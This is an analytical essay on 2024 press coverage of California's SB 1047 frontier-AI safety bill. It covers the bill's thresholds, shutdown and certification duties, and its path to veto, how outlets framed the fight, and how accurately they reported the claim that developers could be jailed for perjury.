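# Press coverage of the 2024 fight over California's AI safety bill, SB 1047

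## What the bill said, and which outlets reported on it

Senate Bill 1047 was a 2024 California bill on the safety of the largest artificial intelligence models. Its author, State Senator Scott Wiener, a Democrat from San Francisco, wanted the companies that build these models to take precautions against catastrophes, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon or knocking out a power grid. Both houses of the Legislature passed the bill in late August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29. By then, people had described it as everything from "light-touch" to "authoritarian", and national newspapers, technology sites and California newsrooms had needed to explain its 26 pages of legal text to their readers.

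### What developers would have had to do

The final version, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), applied only to "covered models", meaning those trained with more than 10^26 operations (single arithmetic steps) at a computing cost above $100 million. Fine-tuning a covered model, or training it further, could also produce a covered model if it used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. A June 2024 staff analysis, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), put the most advanced models of the day at roughly a tenth of the main computing threshold. The bill was therefore about the next generation of models. From 2027 a state agency could have changed the computing thresholds, but the dollar amounts would have changed only with inflation.

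The precautions were meant to prevent only "critical harm", which the bill defined as mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure; harm on the same scale from a model that acted with little human oversight and did something that would be a crime if a person did it; or other harm of comparable gravity. The definition excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere.

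Before training a covered model, a developer would have had to protect it against theft and write a safety and security protocol describing how it would test the model, which safeguards it would use and when it would shut the model down. The bill also required the developer to publish a redacted copy of the protocol and to be able to carry out a "full shutdown", better known as the kill switch, which meant stopping the training and every copy of the model that the developer controlled. Before releasing the model, the developer would have had to assess whether the model could cause critical harm, keep records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests, and take reasonable care over safeguards. It could not have released the model if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained.

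The duties would have continued after release. Each year, starting in 2026, an outside auditor would check compliance, and a chief technology officer or someone more senior would sign a statement about it. The company would have 72 hours to tell the state attorney general about a safety incident, such as a theft of the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) that demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm. Companies that rent out very large computing clusters would have to identify any customer buying enough computing power to train a covered model.

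Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024), a commentary that largely defends the bill, points out that developers would have designed the details of their own safety plans.

The attorney general would have enforced the bill in civil court. The penalty could reach 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model for a first violation and 30 percent for later ones, or $10 million and $30 million for a model right at the $100 million threshold. Those penalties applied only if a violation had caused death, injury, theft or damage to property, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. Brookings wrote that the state could sue only once critical harm had happened or was imminent, but the bill did not require the harm to be "critical" for a penalty, and it listed court orders as a remedy without any condition about harm. The attorney general could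 perhaps have asked a judge to stop a violation early, though it is unclear how a court would have read the clause.

The bill's whistleblower protections and its provision for a public computing cluster got less attention. Developers could not prevent employees from reporting violations or serious risks to the attorney general or the Labor Commissioner, or punish them for it, and had to run an anonymous internal channel for complaints. The protections also covered contractors and unpaid advisers who worked on these risks. The final text called for a 14-member consortium to draw up a plan for the cluster, CalCompute, which would serve researchers and startups, but only if a future state budget funded the planning. Supporters described the bill as creating the cluster itself.

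### From introduction to veto

FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), a page on a bill-tracking site, lists every step. These are the ones that matter for the coverage:

| Date in 2024 | What happened |
|---|---|
| February 7 | Wiener introduces the bill |
| May 21 | The Senate passes it, 32–1 |
| June 20 | Amendments enter the text, among them a narrower shutdown duty |
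| August 15 | The Assembly Appropriations Committee passes it, 11–3, with major changes that enter the text on August 19 |
| August 28 | The Assembly passes it, 48–16 |
| August 29 | The Senate accepts the Assembly's changes, 30–9 |
| September 29 | Newsom vetoes it |

The August 15 changes partly followed suggestions from Anthropic, the San Francisco company that makes the Claude models. Wiener removed the penalty of perjury for false statements in the safety documents that developers would send to the state, leaving ordinary civil liability. He replaced the duty to give "reasonable assurance" that a model posed no unreasonable risk with a duty to take "reasonable care", a standard that courts have applied for centuries. He dropped the Frontier Model Division, a planned regulator, and split its work between the attorney general and the existing Government Operations Agency, with a nine-member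 Board of Frontier Models to approve the agency's rules. Companies would no longer face penalties for poor safety practice alone. The earlier version had allowed punishment before any harm occurred, the New York Times reported in *California A.I. Bill Is Amended; Vote Is Expected by End of August*. The August text also set the $10 million minimum for fine-tuning and clarified that the shutdown duty covered only models the developer still controlled.

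Published accounts disagree about the Assembly vote. The Los Angeles Times' *AI safety bill passes California Legislature* (2024) reports 41–9, as does Shirin Ghaffary's Bloomberg report, *Landmark bill aimed at stopping AI from causing ‘severe harm’* (2024), which Fortune also ran. Bloomberg Law's *AI Public Safety Risk Legislation Sent to California Governor* (2024) reports 41–7, and a press release from Senator Scott Wiener's office, *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*, reports 49–15. The roll call in the California State Assembly's *Assembly Journal* (2024) names 48 members in favor and 16 against.

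Ghaffary's report probably carried an early count, since it went up less than two hours after the roll call and Assembly members can add or change votes after the result is clear. A bill needs 41 votes in the 80-seat Assembly, so 41–9 suggests that this one barely passed. The Associated Press did describe a narrow win in the report that ABC News ran as *California advances landmark legislation to regulate large AI models*, but the final margin was three to one. Some confusion remained on September 11, when Campus Technology's *California Passes AI Safety Legislation, Awaits Governor's Signature* (2024) gave the Assembly vote as 45–15 and described the bill as awaiting a Senate vote that had taken place 13 days earlier.

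The bill's three sponsors were the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group; Economic Security California Action; and Encode Justice, a youth organization. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited AI researchers, supported it, as did Elon Musk and several former OpenAI employees. LAist, a Los Angeles public radio newsroom, listed Anthropic among the supporters by the time of the Assembly vote. Meta, Google and OpenAI opposed the bill, along with the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, the startup accelerator Y Combinator, the California Chamber of Commerce and the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li. On August 15, eight California Democrats in Congress asked Newsom to veto the bill if it reached him. Nancy Pelosi also opposed it.

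### Who covered it

Three groups of outlets covered the bill. National newsrooms and wire services included the Associated Press, Bloomberg, the New York Times and NPR. The technology trade press included TechCrunch and Tech Brew, a newsletter for business readers. In California, the Los Angeles Times and CalMatters, a nonprofit newsroom that covers state government, did much of the reporting. Fortune is harder to classify because it is a national business magazine that published both its own technology reporting and Bloomberg's.

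The same few reporters covered the bill repeatedly: Trân Nguyễn at the Associated Press, Ghaffary at Bloomberg, Maxwell Zeff at TechCrunch, Wendy Lee at the Los Angeles Times and Khari Johnson at CalMatters. ABC News also ran the Associated Press's reports, Fortune ran Ghaffary's, and the discussion site Slashdot posted long extracts from Zeff's. A reader who saw the story in five places may therefore have read only two reporters, and a mistake in one wire report could appear on many sites.

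The kind of article a claim appeared in also matters. A news report is supposed to describe the bill and the argument over it. An opinion article gives the view of the person who signs it, often someone with a stake, and an editorial gives the view of the outlet's editorial board, which works separately from its reporters. On August 28 Fortune's site carried both Ghaffary's news report on the Assembly vote and an opinion article by Bengio urging support for the bill. The Los Angeles Times editorial board backed the bill, while the paper's news pages quoted both camps. The separation between the board and the newsroom is not complete, since one of the paper's August news reports quoted Meta's policy manager from a meeting he had held with the board. A false statement in a guest writer's opinion article reflects on the writer and the editing, but it is weak evidence about the outlet's reporting.

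### Frames

A frame is the storyline a report uses to organize its facts. It determines what the report treats as the problem and who is involved in it. Two reports can agree on every fact and still use different frames, as coverage of the August 15 amendments showed.

Zeff (2024) reported the committee's decision for TechCrunch in *California weakens bill to prevent AI disasters before final vote*, a headline that went on to mention advice from Anthropic. The Los Angeles Times published *This controversial California AI bill was amended to quell Silicon Valley fears* (2024) a day later. The TechCrunch headline presents the amendments as reducing the public's protection from AI disasters, while the Los Angeles Times headline presents them as a remedy for the industry's fears about the bill. The articles differ mostly in these headlines, which are all that many readers see. The Los Angeles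 Times also noted that some people thought the changes weakened the bill, and it quoted Russell Wald of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, who opposed the bill and thought the changes were mostly for show. Zeff included Wiener's view that the amendments were reasonable.

Much of the SB 1047 coverage uses one of two frames. Articles in the innovation-versus-safety frame present the bill as a tradeoff between economic progress and protection from AI. Articles in the divided-industry frame present it as a dispute within Silicon Valley and focus on who has taken which side. Neither frame is false, but a reporter can write a whole article in either one without explaining what a covered model is.

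### The ten test reports

Whether reporters checked claims against the bill is a narrower question than how they framed it. By June, the staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection had written that the bill had generated "misconception" and had set out to correct it. The staff were not neutral; they called the bill's requirements the bare minimum Californians should expect. Opponents repeatedly made three claims: that developers could go to jail, that the bill would end open-source AI, and that startups would carry the burden.

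Ten news reports serve as a test of how the press handled them. Four appeared on Fortune's site, on July 2, July 15, August 26 and August 28, the last of them Ghaffary's. The others are from Tech Brew (July 31), CalMatters (August 12) and the New York Times (August 14), plus the reports on the veto by the Associated Press, NPR and the Los Angeles Times, all of September 29. The same questions go to each report, for each claim:

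- Does the claim appear at all?
- If it does, does the reporter attribute it to someone?
- Does the report give the part of the bill that bears on the claim, or the threshold for a covered model?
- Does anyone in the report rebut it?

Repeating a claim about what the bill does without comparing it with the bill's text is unchecked repetition, even if the article names the person who made the claim. Including a rebuttal helps, but it doesn't check the claim. If a venture capitalist says the bill covers startups and Wiener says it doesn't, readers learn only that the two disagree. Citing the bill's $100 million figure would let readers see who is right.

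The test uses these ten articles because their full text was openly available, which is a poor way to choose a sample. Four are from Fortune's site, and none are from TechCrunch, which followed the bill closely. Three were published on the same day. A count such as "four out of ten" therefore describes only these articles and can't be used as a rate for the press as a whole.

Five of the reports came out before the August 15 amendments and five after, so a fair check compares each report with the bill's text on the day the report was published. For example, mentioning the perjury penalty was correct on August 12 but would have been out of date on August 26.

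## February to July 2024: from a little-noticed bill to "innovation versus safety"

Reporters noticed SB 1047 in its first weeks, but there was no fight to cover yet. The Washington Post's *California Lawmaker Unveils Landmark AI Bill* (2024), which a data center trade site reprinted on February 12, is mostly about Congress, which had held hearings but passed nothing. State legislatures had 407 AI bills pending, more than twice as many as the previous September, and California was big enough to set a standard for everyone else. About halfway down, the Post predicted "criticism from a large section of Silicon Valley" but quoted none. The only startup founder in the article thought it was good that people were considering the subject at all.

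*California Lawmakers Take On AI Regulation With a Host of Bills*, published on February 16 by the San Francisco public radio station KQED, took the same approach and put SB 1047 at the head of about 30 bills pending in Sacramento. The article's skeptic, UC Berkeley professor Hany Farid, doubted that such rules would be very effective and that individual states should be writing them, but he did not raise concerns about innovation.

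KQED also told readers that the bill would cover the companies building the largest models and "not the wee startups". The press release from Senator Scott Wiener's office, *Senator Wiener Introduces Legislation to Ensure Safe Development*, had been more careful, exempting only startups "developing less potent models". Eric He (2024) went through the original text section by section for Politico's subscription service in *As Congress stalls on AI regulation, sweeping California proposal would set benchmark*. The bill covered a model if its developer trained it with more than 10^26 operations, but also if it could be expected to perform about as well as such a model, or had similar general abilities despite less training. The definition included no dollar figure, so a startup that cheaply matched the largest companies' models might have come under the bill. A later version added a $100 million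 threshold, which settled most of this question.

Other outlets framed the bill differently, and no single storyline dominated yet. StateScoop's *California bill would form new AI regulation division* led with the proposed state office. Government Technology's *New bills would regulate AI development, criminalize misuse* listed SB 1047 among several bills filed before a deadline. *Legislation Introduced in California to Regulate Artificial Intelligence* (Gillmore, 2024) opened with experts who warn that AI could threaten humanity.

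In *California leads in U.S. efforts to rein in AI* (Albergotti, 2024), a February 23 interview for the news site Semafor, Wiener said he had braced himself for yelling over SB 1047, but "that has not happened". Asked whether regulating AI had cost him any dinner invitations, he replied that more people seemed angry about another of his bills, which would have limited the speed of new cars.

On March 14, a Politico reporter wrote that, of the dozen or more AI bills that year, SB 1047 had the most potential for friction with the industry. The Chamber of Progress, a trade group funded by Amazon and Apple among others, had already called it a "blow to competition". The reporter also noted that regulating models that didn't exist yet had a tactical advantage, since opponents might object less loudly, as they did for about three months.

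### June: the opposition gets organized

Even after the Senate vote on May 21, SB 1047 was one AI bill among many. On May 30, the Associated Press roundup *California's push for measures targeting AI discrimination and deepfakes* (Nguyễn, 2024), which Fortune ran, led with algorithmic discrimination and public trust. The same day, *What You Need to Know About California AI Legislation* (He and Izaguirre, 2024) surveyed the year's bills for Politico's subscribers.

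Then investors and startups began to campaign against the bill. Y Combinator wrote a letter for about 140 founders, and Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) followed with its own. The campaign affected how news articles opened. In February the Post had begun with a lawmaker introducing a bill. On June 7 Bloomberg Law's *AI Startups Push to Limit or Kill California Public Safety Bill* (2024) began with Silicon Valley entrepreneurs trying to stop the bill because it "could stifle innovation". Its second sentence described Wiener trying to calm them down.

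The Financial Times reported the backlash the same day, in an article that circulated as *Outcry from big AI firms over California AI kill switch bill* (2024). It described the duties the bill would impose, then the claims that they would drive startups out of the state and stop companies such as Meta from running open-source models. Ten days later, a headline in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists called the bill a "lightning rod".

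Most of the coverage that summer focused on who opposed the bill, but Quach (2024), in *AI safety bill driven by fears Trump would reverse efforts*, a Semafor scoop of June 5, examined who wanted it and why. The bill's backers worried that a second Trump administration would cancel President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which required companies to test powerful models and share the results with the government. Quach also traced links between the backers and effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that partly funds work on catastrophic AI risk, and noted that Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, also advised Elon Musk's company xAI. The innovation objection appears in the article, but well below the politics.

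### The "kill switch"

The bill's "full shutdown" was popularly called a "kill switch" almost from the start, and lawyers used the term before newspapers did. The law firm Benesch's *California Senator Scott Wiener Introduced New Bill* (2024), a client alert of February 15, had "Kill Switch" in its full headline. A few days earlier, the Post had described the requirement without using the phrase, writing that companies would have to build models that could be shut down completely.

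The phrase "kill switch" also appeared in coverage of other AI safety measures. On May 21, the day of the Senate vote, CNBC ran a headline about technology companies' voluntary pledge of AI safety measures, "including a 'kill switch'". The Financial Times used the phrase 17 days later for the California requirement that companies were protesting.

It's unclear which side the "kill switch" label helped. It could have helped supporters by suggesting that the technology was dangerous enough to need one, or opponents by suggesting that the government would control it, though the bill would have left that control with the developer. A clearer problem is that the label omits the conditions on the shutdown requirement. Axios' *California's AI safety squeeze* (2024), published on June 26, described a duty to be able to shut down an advanced AI "at any time", although amendments had narrowed that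 duty six days earlier. News outlets also used the phrase less consistently than the headlines suggest. Tech Brew wrote of an "emergency shutdown" in July, and two of that month's most prominent reports, from the Associated Press and Fortune, didn't mention the requirement.

### Three openings

Readers' impressions depended a great deal on an article's first few paragraphs. Three July articles show how much these could differ: the Associated Press report *California is eyeing legislation that would make AI firms ensure their systems* (Nguyễn, 2024), which Fortune carried; Fortune's own *California AI bill SB-1047 sparks fierce debate* (Goldman, 2024); and Tech Brew's *California's AI safety bill has divided the tech industry*, by Patrick Kulp.

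| | Nguyễn, July 2 | Goldman, July 15 | Tech Brew, July 31 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First people or companies named | Meta and Google | Scott Wiener | Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio |
| First specific catastrophe | Paragraph 1 | Paragraph 7 | None |
| $100 million threshold | Paragraph 3 | Paragraph 7 | Paragraph 15 |

Nguyễn opened with a vivid description of the harm the bill was meant to prevent, AI systems that someone could use to "wipe out the state's electric grid or help build chemical weapons", but added that unnamed experts thought only that such things might become possible. Meta and Google's objections appeared in the second paragraph, before Nguyễn introduced the bill's author, and the article never named the famous researchers who supported the bill. The companies first argued that the law should target people who misuse AI, not developers. The article never uses the word "innovation",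 which makes it an exception to the summer's pattern. By the third paragraph, Nguyễn had also explained that the bill applied only above $100 million and that no existing model had cost that much.

Editors could still emphasize different parts of the same report. Fortune's headline was about the electric grid and chemical weapons, while the headline of ABC News' *California considers unique safety regulations for AI companies* ended with technology firms' opposition. *Californian AI safety bill moving forward despite challenges* (Lacourt, 2024), a legal bulletin from the European Audiovisual Observatory, repeated the wire report's line about the grid and chemical weapons almost word for word.

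Goldman opens with the dispute between people who want AI regulated for safety and people who think regulation could stifle innovation, and spends the next several paragraphs describing it. Only then does Goldman mention mass-casualty weapons and cyberattacks, in the same paragraph as the $100 million figure. That paragraph comes late, but it is good because it explains in three sentences which companies the bill covered and what it was supposed to prevent.

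Tech Brew's article opened with a "showdown" and then grouped people under the label "Who's in what corner". The second paragraph mentions a cost and computing threshold without giving either number. The article never names a catastrophe that the bill was meant to prevent, so a reader could finish it with almost no idea of the bill's purpose. The specific harms it describes are all harms to developers: open-source programmers unable to shut down other people's copies, small companies without lawyers, and developers held liable for what their customers do.

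A second problem with the article is the order of information. Wiener says in the eleventh paragraph that the bill covers only huge models and that startups won't have to comply. The number readers need to judge this comes four paragraphs later, after the article has moved on to Meta and Google. Kulp also misstated the computing threshold as 10^26 operations *per second*, when the bill counted the total operations used in training. A computer running at that speed would reach the bill's threshold in one second.

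Tech Brew printed the bill's dollar threshold, but Axios said only that the bill had "a very high threshold" for computing power and money. About five bullet points later, Axios quoted Wiener complaining of misinformation that the bill would apply to startups, without giving readers a number to check his complaint against.

### Jets and Sharks

Wiener, the bill's author, supplied the best-known image of the fight when he told Goldman that it was like the Jets and the Sharks, the rival street gangs in *West Side Story*, with AI safety experts on one side and some of the biggest names in venture capital on the other. "I did not appreciate how toxic the division is," he said, less than five months after telling Semafor that he was pleasantly surprised.

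Fortune put the comparison in the headline and attributed it to the senator. The article has also circulated under the headline *It's AI's "Sharks vs. Jets"*, which presents the comparison as the magazine's own. In the article, Goldman objected that comparing the debate to a gang war over turf hid how serious the issues were, even if it might look like an entertaining clash between "doomers" and "accelerationists", people who want AI built as fast as possible. Many people wanted regulation to deal with bias, privacy violations and lost jobs. Others worried about regulatory capture, meaning rules that end up protecting the big companies they were supposed to restrain.

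Neither of those concerns fits the article's opening sentence very well. Worry about capture is worry about competition, and people who want strict rules can share it. Goldman gave such people more room than most reporters did that summer. One was Yacine Jernite, a researcher at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing open models, who agreed with the bill's aim of making developers accountable. He objected that its drafters had misunderstood who trains large models, which can include public bodies, charities and coalitions of researchers as well as companies. His position didn't fit either side of the gang war the article described. The headline and first four paragraphs, though, present the dispute that way, and readers who stopped there would have missed the criticism of that framing.

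### How the innovation-versus-safety frame works

In this frame, each camp stands for something good, supporters for safety and opponents for innovation, and the Legislature has to decide how much of one to trade for the other. The frame is convenient for reporters because it fits in a sentence and requires no opinion on whether AI is dangerous. The wording barely varied. "Stifle innovation", or a close variant, appears in Bloomberg Law on June 7, in Axios on June 26 and in the first sentence of Goldman on July 15. It also appears in the introduction to a July 2 NPR interview, Connecticut Public's *Calif. bill would take steps to ensure AI models won't cause catastrophic* (2024). That introduction mentions mass casualties but presents the dispute as one within the AI field, between "some AI developers" and "others in the field".

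The catastrophes in the "innovation versus safety" debate were specific and easy to picture but depended on future models, while the loss of innovation was vague but sounded more immediate. Reporters were good at flagging the catastrophes as speculative, as Quach did in calling the scenarios "still hypothetical". The damage to innovation was also a forecast, made mostly by people with money at stake. Reporters attributed it properly but seldom asked how large the damage would be. None of the Associated Press, Axios, Fortune and Tech Brew articles estimated what compliance would cost a company already spending $100 million to train a model.

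Supporters disputed that the bill traded innovation for safety, saying companies were already doing much of what it asked. Hendrycks, whose group sponsored the bill, told Bloomberg that most of them were running safety tests because of Biden's executive order, which a future president could cancel, and that the bill would make such testing law. Technology companies had also made voluntary safety pledges, including the ones in CNBC's May headline. If Hendrycks was right, the bill added little burden on innovation, and something else had to explain the opposition. Goldman reported Hendrycks's argument in the seventeenth paragraph, and the Associated Press, Axios and Tech Brew articles left it out.

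The argument was also somewhat too simple. The Washington Post had pointed out in February that the bill went further than the executive order by requiring protections against hacking, shielding whistleblowers and compelling the tests. A company can also make a promise sincerely and still not want a state attorney general to enforce it. But readers needed to see this disagreement more than any other, because it was about what the bill would have changed in practice, which a reporter could have checked by comparing the companies' pledges with the bill's text.

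The "innovation versus safety" framing also obscured the views of critics who thought the bill aimed at the wrong harms. Andrew Ng, a former head of Google Brain and one of the bill's best-known opponents, told Goldman that he would love to see regulation against non-consensual deepfake pornography. Daniel Jeffries, who ran an AI startup, preferred to talk about autonomous weapons, self-driving cars and scammers who clone a relative's voice. Both were asking for rules, but on different things. Wiener replied that other bills dealt with deepfakes and discrimination, and that "you can't do everything in one bill". That is a reasonable answer, but it concerns priorities, which don't fit on a scale from innovation to safety.

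The same goes for people who cared mainly about AI already in use. KQED's *How California Lawmakers' AI Bills Could Set a New Code of Conduct* noted that some experts criticized the omissions in Wiener's bill, while the industry attacked its provisions. The Markup's *Trump wants even looser AI guardrails* (2024), published after the veto, quoted Samantha Gordon of the advocacy group TechEquity on companies and governments that let pattern-matching systems make decisions for them. Advocates who share Gordon's concerns want more regulation, but they may still have seen little value in a bill about biological weapons.

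People also disagreed about whether the federal government or the states should regulate AI, and whether the rules should apply to models or to their users. *State Senator Scott Wiener on His Controversial AI Bill, SB 1047* (Frazier, Wiener and Patja, 2024), a podcast episode from the legal site Lawfare, listed both disputes. Someone who thought AI extremely dangerous could take either side in each.

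The frame's oddest omission is the bill's claim to promote innovation, a word in its official title. Wiener had told Albergotti that innovation and safety "go hand in hand", partly because unsafe products would destroy public confidence. The bill also proposed CalCompute, the public computing cluster. In March He had covered CalCompute at length and quoted one of its sponsors on preserving the "scrappy garage startup". The June and July articles from Axios, the Associated Press, Fortune and Tech Brew don't mention CalCompute. A program for startups inside a safety bill didn't fit easily into coverage that cast the bill's opponents as the side of innovation.

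### The case for the frame

Reporters were accurate when they summarized the opposition as a worry about innovation, because opponents argued mainly on those grounds, in public and at length. Y Combinator warned in its letter that the bill could "gravely harm" California's ability to keep its AI talent. In its own letter, a16z predicted that the bill would chill investment, open-source development and small business. Wagner, an investor, made the innovation argument in an opinion article for The Information, *California's Effort to Regulate AI Would Stifle Innovation*. Governor Newsom, whose signature the bill needed, had warned that overregulation could put the state in a "perilous position".

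Reporters also could not have adopted Wiener's view that safety and innovation don't conflict without taking his side, just as an article built on the word "stifle" took the investors' side. Safety rules usually impose some burden, and the two sides disagreed about whether these would impose a large one. In a short article, using each side's preferred word is defensible.

The objection was also a standard one, which makes it weak evidence about this bill. In late June, CPA Practice Advisor (2024) ran a roundup of roughly 50 California AI bills, including one that would require human oversight of driverless trucks. Groups representing large technology companies said the proposed legislation could stifle innovation and creativity. If the same objection fits a trucking bill and a bill about biological weapons, a reader learns little from it about either, and reporters ought to ask which provisions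 would stifle innovation. In SB 1047, the plausible candidates were the duty to assess risks before release, responsibility for models that other people had modified, and vague standards that a new agency could fill in later. Goldman covered all of these, and Tech Brew covered some.

Fortune's site eventually put the "innovation versus safety" frame in a headline. Brice (2024), *Landmark bill aimed at reducing AI's potentially catastrophic danger*, was published on August 26, and its headline continued that the bill "would either save lives or stifle innovation". The bill could have done both, or it could have done neither for some time because, according to Wiener, no model that existed then was large enough to be covered.

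## The claim that developers could be jailed

The claim that developers could be jailed had the clearest basis in the bill of the three claims that opponents kept making. Until the August amendments, SB 1047 required companies to certify their compliance to the state "under penalty of perjury", and perjury is a felony in California. An executive could in principle have gone to jail for lying in a certification. But by late June, startup founders were hearing that they could go to jail if someone else misused their software, which the bill never provided for.

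### What companies would have certified

The July 3 version of the bill, the last before the August changes, required the developer of a covered model to certify to the planned Frontier Model Division, under penalty of perjury, that it had met the bill's safety duties. The first certification was due within 30 days of the model's release, and another was due every year while the model remained in use. A senior officer had to sign the annual certification, so the risk fell on an executive rather than a programmer.

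Parts of the certification covered the past, such as which tests the company had run and which materials the signing officer had reviewed. Other parts were forecasts. The company had to describe the critical harms its model "may reasonably cause or enable" and assess the risk that its safety protocol would fail to prevent them, so it was not swearing that the model was harmless.

The protocol had to provide "reasonable assurance" that the company would not produce a model posing an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The bill's one-sentence definition stated that reasonable assurance "does not mean full certainty or practical certainty", but did not specify how much assurance would be enough.

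### What perjury requires

The Judicial Council of California's *CALCRIM No. 2640. Perjury* (2025) is the state's standard jury instruction for perjury trials and dates from 2006. The prosecution must prove that the defendant willfully stated something as true while knowing it was false, and intended to certify falsely. The false statement must also be material, meaning that it would probably influence the outcome. A defendant who believed the statement is not guilty, even if mistaken, and one witness's word is not enough to prove the statement false. The California Penal Code's *Section 126* (2024) sets the punishment at two, three or four years' imprisonment.

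Suppose a company tests a model and finds no sign that it could help anyone make a weapon, and an officer certifies that result. If someone uses the model to make a weapon a year later, the officer was wrong but did not commit perjury. It would be perjury if the tests had shown that the model could help and the officer knowingly certified the opposite.

Section 125 of the California Penal Code, reprinted in *Perjury And Subornation Of Perjury* (2007), treats an unqualified statement of something a person does not know to be true as a knowing falsehood. An officer could have reduced the risk of perjury by stating any doubts in the risk assessment. But the officer also had to certify compliance with the whole section of the bill, including duties to use "reasonable safeguards" and "other reasonable measures". Nobody yet knew what a court would consider reasonable for a model more powerful than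 any in existence.

### How lying became failing to anticipate

An early version of the objection was good. In its June 7 report on the startups' campaign, Bloomberg Law quoted a critic named Lengerich, who thought perjury made sense for "retrospective statements" but not for a forecast about a general-purpose tool. At the time, the bill called for a statement about a model's hazardous capabilities before training began. The June 20 amendments removed the "limited duty exemption" that this statement was part of, and the July text required the first certification after release.

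The day before those amendments, a16z published *What You Need to Know About SB 1047*, an interview with one of its partners, Midha (2024). The introduction said that misrepresenting a model's capabilities to the new agency "could land a developer in jail for perjury". That is close to the law if "misrepresenting" means lying. Further down, Midha claimed that developers had to "prove that their models can't possibly be used" for any of the hazardous capabilities. Midha also presented jail as a risk of doing AI research, not just of lying to the agency, by saying that no rational founder would "risk jail time or financial ruin just to advance the state of the art".

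The most widely repeated sentence came from Y Combinator's letter to the chairs of two Assembly committees. Silicon Republic's *Y Combinator rallies start-ups against California's AI safety bill* quoted the letter's warning that "AI software developers could go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse". The warning omits that the crime required a false statement. Perjury also requires knowing that the statement is false, and a developer who failed to anticipate a misuse would not have known about it. The founders also argued, correctly, that developers often can't predict every use of their models, but this helps explain why an honest officer would have had a defense.

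Politico's California newsletter reported the letter on June 21 in *'Little Tech' brings a big flex to Sacramento* (2024). It attributed the argument to the startups and included the step missing from their sentence, which was that developers would have to certify compliance every year under penalty of perjury. The startups argued that any misuse could therefore send developers to jail. With that step included, a careful reader could see that the conclusion didn't follow, which was harder to see from the quotation alone.

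Critics also claimed that companies would have to vouch for their models completely. The R Street Institute's *Coalition Letter on California bill SB-1047* used the word "guarantee" and blamed the exemption that the June amendments later removed. In other statements, a16z objected to an "unobtainable requirement" that developers "certify that their AI models cannot be used to cause harm". The journalist Garrison Lovely's article in The Nation, *California's AI Safety Bill Is a Mask-Off Moment for the Industry* (2024), quoted the bill's definition of reasonable assurance, which contradicts a16z's claim. The article was weaker on the claim that founders could go to jail for "innocent paperwork mistakes". It listed this among the critics' exaggerations, but answered it with Wiener's denial and a supporter's prediction and didn't explain what perjury is.

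### Andrew Ng's version

Ng made a more careful case in *California's Proposed AI Safety Law Puts Developers at Risk*, a letter to readers of his AI newsletter. He quoted the certification's requirements and asked how a team could declare, under penalty of perjury, which harms a model might cause when leading researchers didn't know. Perjury, he wrote, could lead to "fines and even jail time". After noting that he was not a lawyer, he suggested in a parenthesis relying on expert advice as a way to show "no intent to lie", so he knew that intent mattered.

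Ng then described a different danger, in which a company adopts safeguards it sincerely considers reasonable, but an "aggressive prosecutor" persuades a jury years later that they weren't. This was a real concern about the bill's civil penalties, because a court would have had to decide what was reasonable. But it does not describe perjury well, since perjury depends on what the officer knew and intended when signing. A jury could find the safeguards inadequate and still have no reason to think the officer had lied. Ng used the words "prosecutor" and "conviction" for what would mostly have been a civil case, so a reader could easily conclude that developers would go to jail if a jury later found their safeguards unreasonable.

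### Wiener's reply, and a16z's answer

Senator Wiener (2024) answered the investors on July 1 in *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z*, which listed the jail claim first among their errors and called it "categorically false". "Good faith mistakes are not perjury," he wrote, and neither were wrong predictions about a model's performance or harms that resulted from the model. He was right about the law, apart from the complication about unqualified statements.

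Senator Scott Wiener went too far in accusing the investors of stirring up fear of "criminal exposure that simply does not exist in the bill". The bill did contain criminal exposure, though it was much narrower than Y Combinator claimed. Wiener was talking about honest mistakes, and he acknowledged in the next paragraph that people who intentionally lied to the government could face criminal liability. But the official summary at the top of the July text described the bill as "expanding the scope of the crime of perjury". *Block SB 1047*, an opponent's post on From the New World, quoted the Senate Appropriations Committee's estimate of "hundreds of thousands of dollars" in extra incarceration costs for counties.

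On August 2, a16z (2024) conceded that Wiener was "generally correct" that perjury requires purposeful conduct, but argued that the standard was willfulness, not intent. That distinction doesn't help the firm much, because the jury instruction also requires an intent to certify falsely. Section 125 would have given it a better argument, but its discussion of perjury doesn't mention that section. The firm also complained that developers would have to swear to the risks of their products before selling them, but the text it was criticizing set the first deadline after release.

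The firm's better argument, which Wiener's explanation of perjury doesn't answer, was that officers who feared prosecution would disclose too much. When deciding which risks to include and how to describe them, they would worry about leaving out some dire but unlikely outcome, and their lawyers would tell them to list everything. The firm cited research on financial reporting by Joost Impink and colleagues, which found that beyond a certain point more disclosure was associated with worse decisions by analysts. This could have happened even if no prosecutor ever brought a case, and it would have made the bill less effective, because the state would have received long lists of remote dangers instead of a frank assessment.

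### The prosecutor problem

Brookings reviewed the argument on September 27, two days before the veto, and sided mostly with Wiener. It quoted a more extreme version of the claim, in which the Frontier Model Division would have "police powers" to jail people for the "thoughtcrime" of AI research. The division would have reviewed the certifications, published summaries and advised the attorney general, but it would have had no police powers. Brookings also noted that prosecutors rarely charge perjury and win convictions even more rarely, because intent is hard to prove, and that the threat mainly serves to emphasize the need for truthful testimony.

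But Brookings treated whether criminal liability was appropriate as a separate question, and noted a warning that an ambitious prosecutor could use the clause against a company. This was the critics' strongest point. The bill left its enforcement almost entirely to the attorney general, in civil court, but perjury is an ordinary crime, so a county district attorney could have charged it independently. After a disaster involving a famous AI company, that prosecutor would have had a signed certificate, vague standards and probably many internal emails in which engineers expressed doubts. A conviction would still have required proof of a knowing falsehood, but a prosecutor could have opened an investigation without that proof, and a company might reasonably have feared one.

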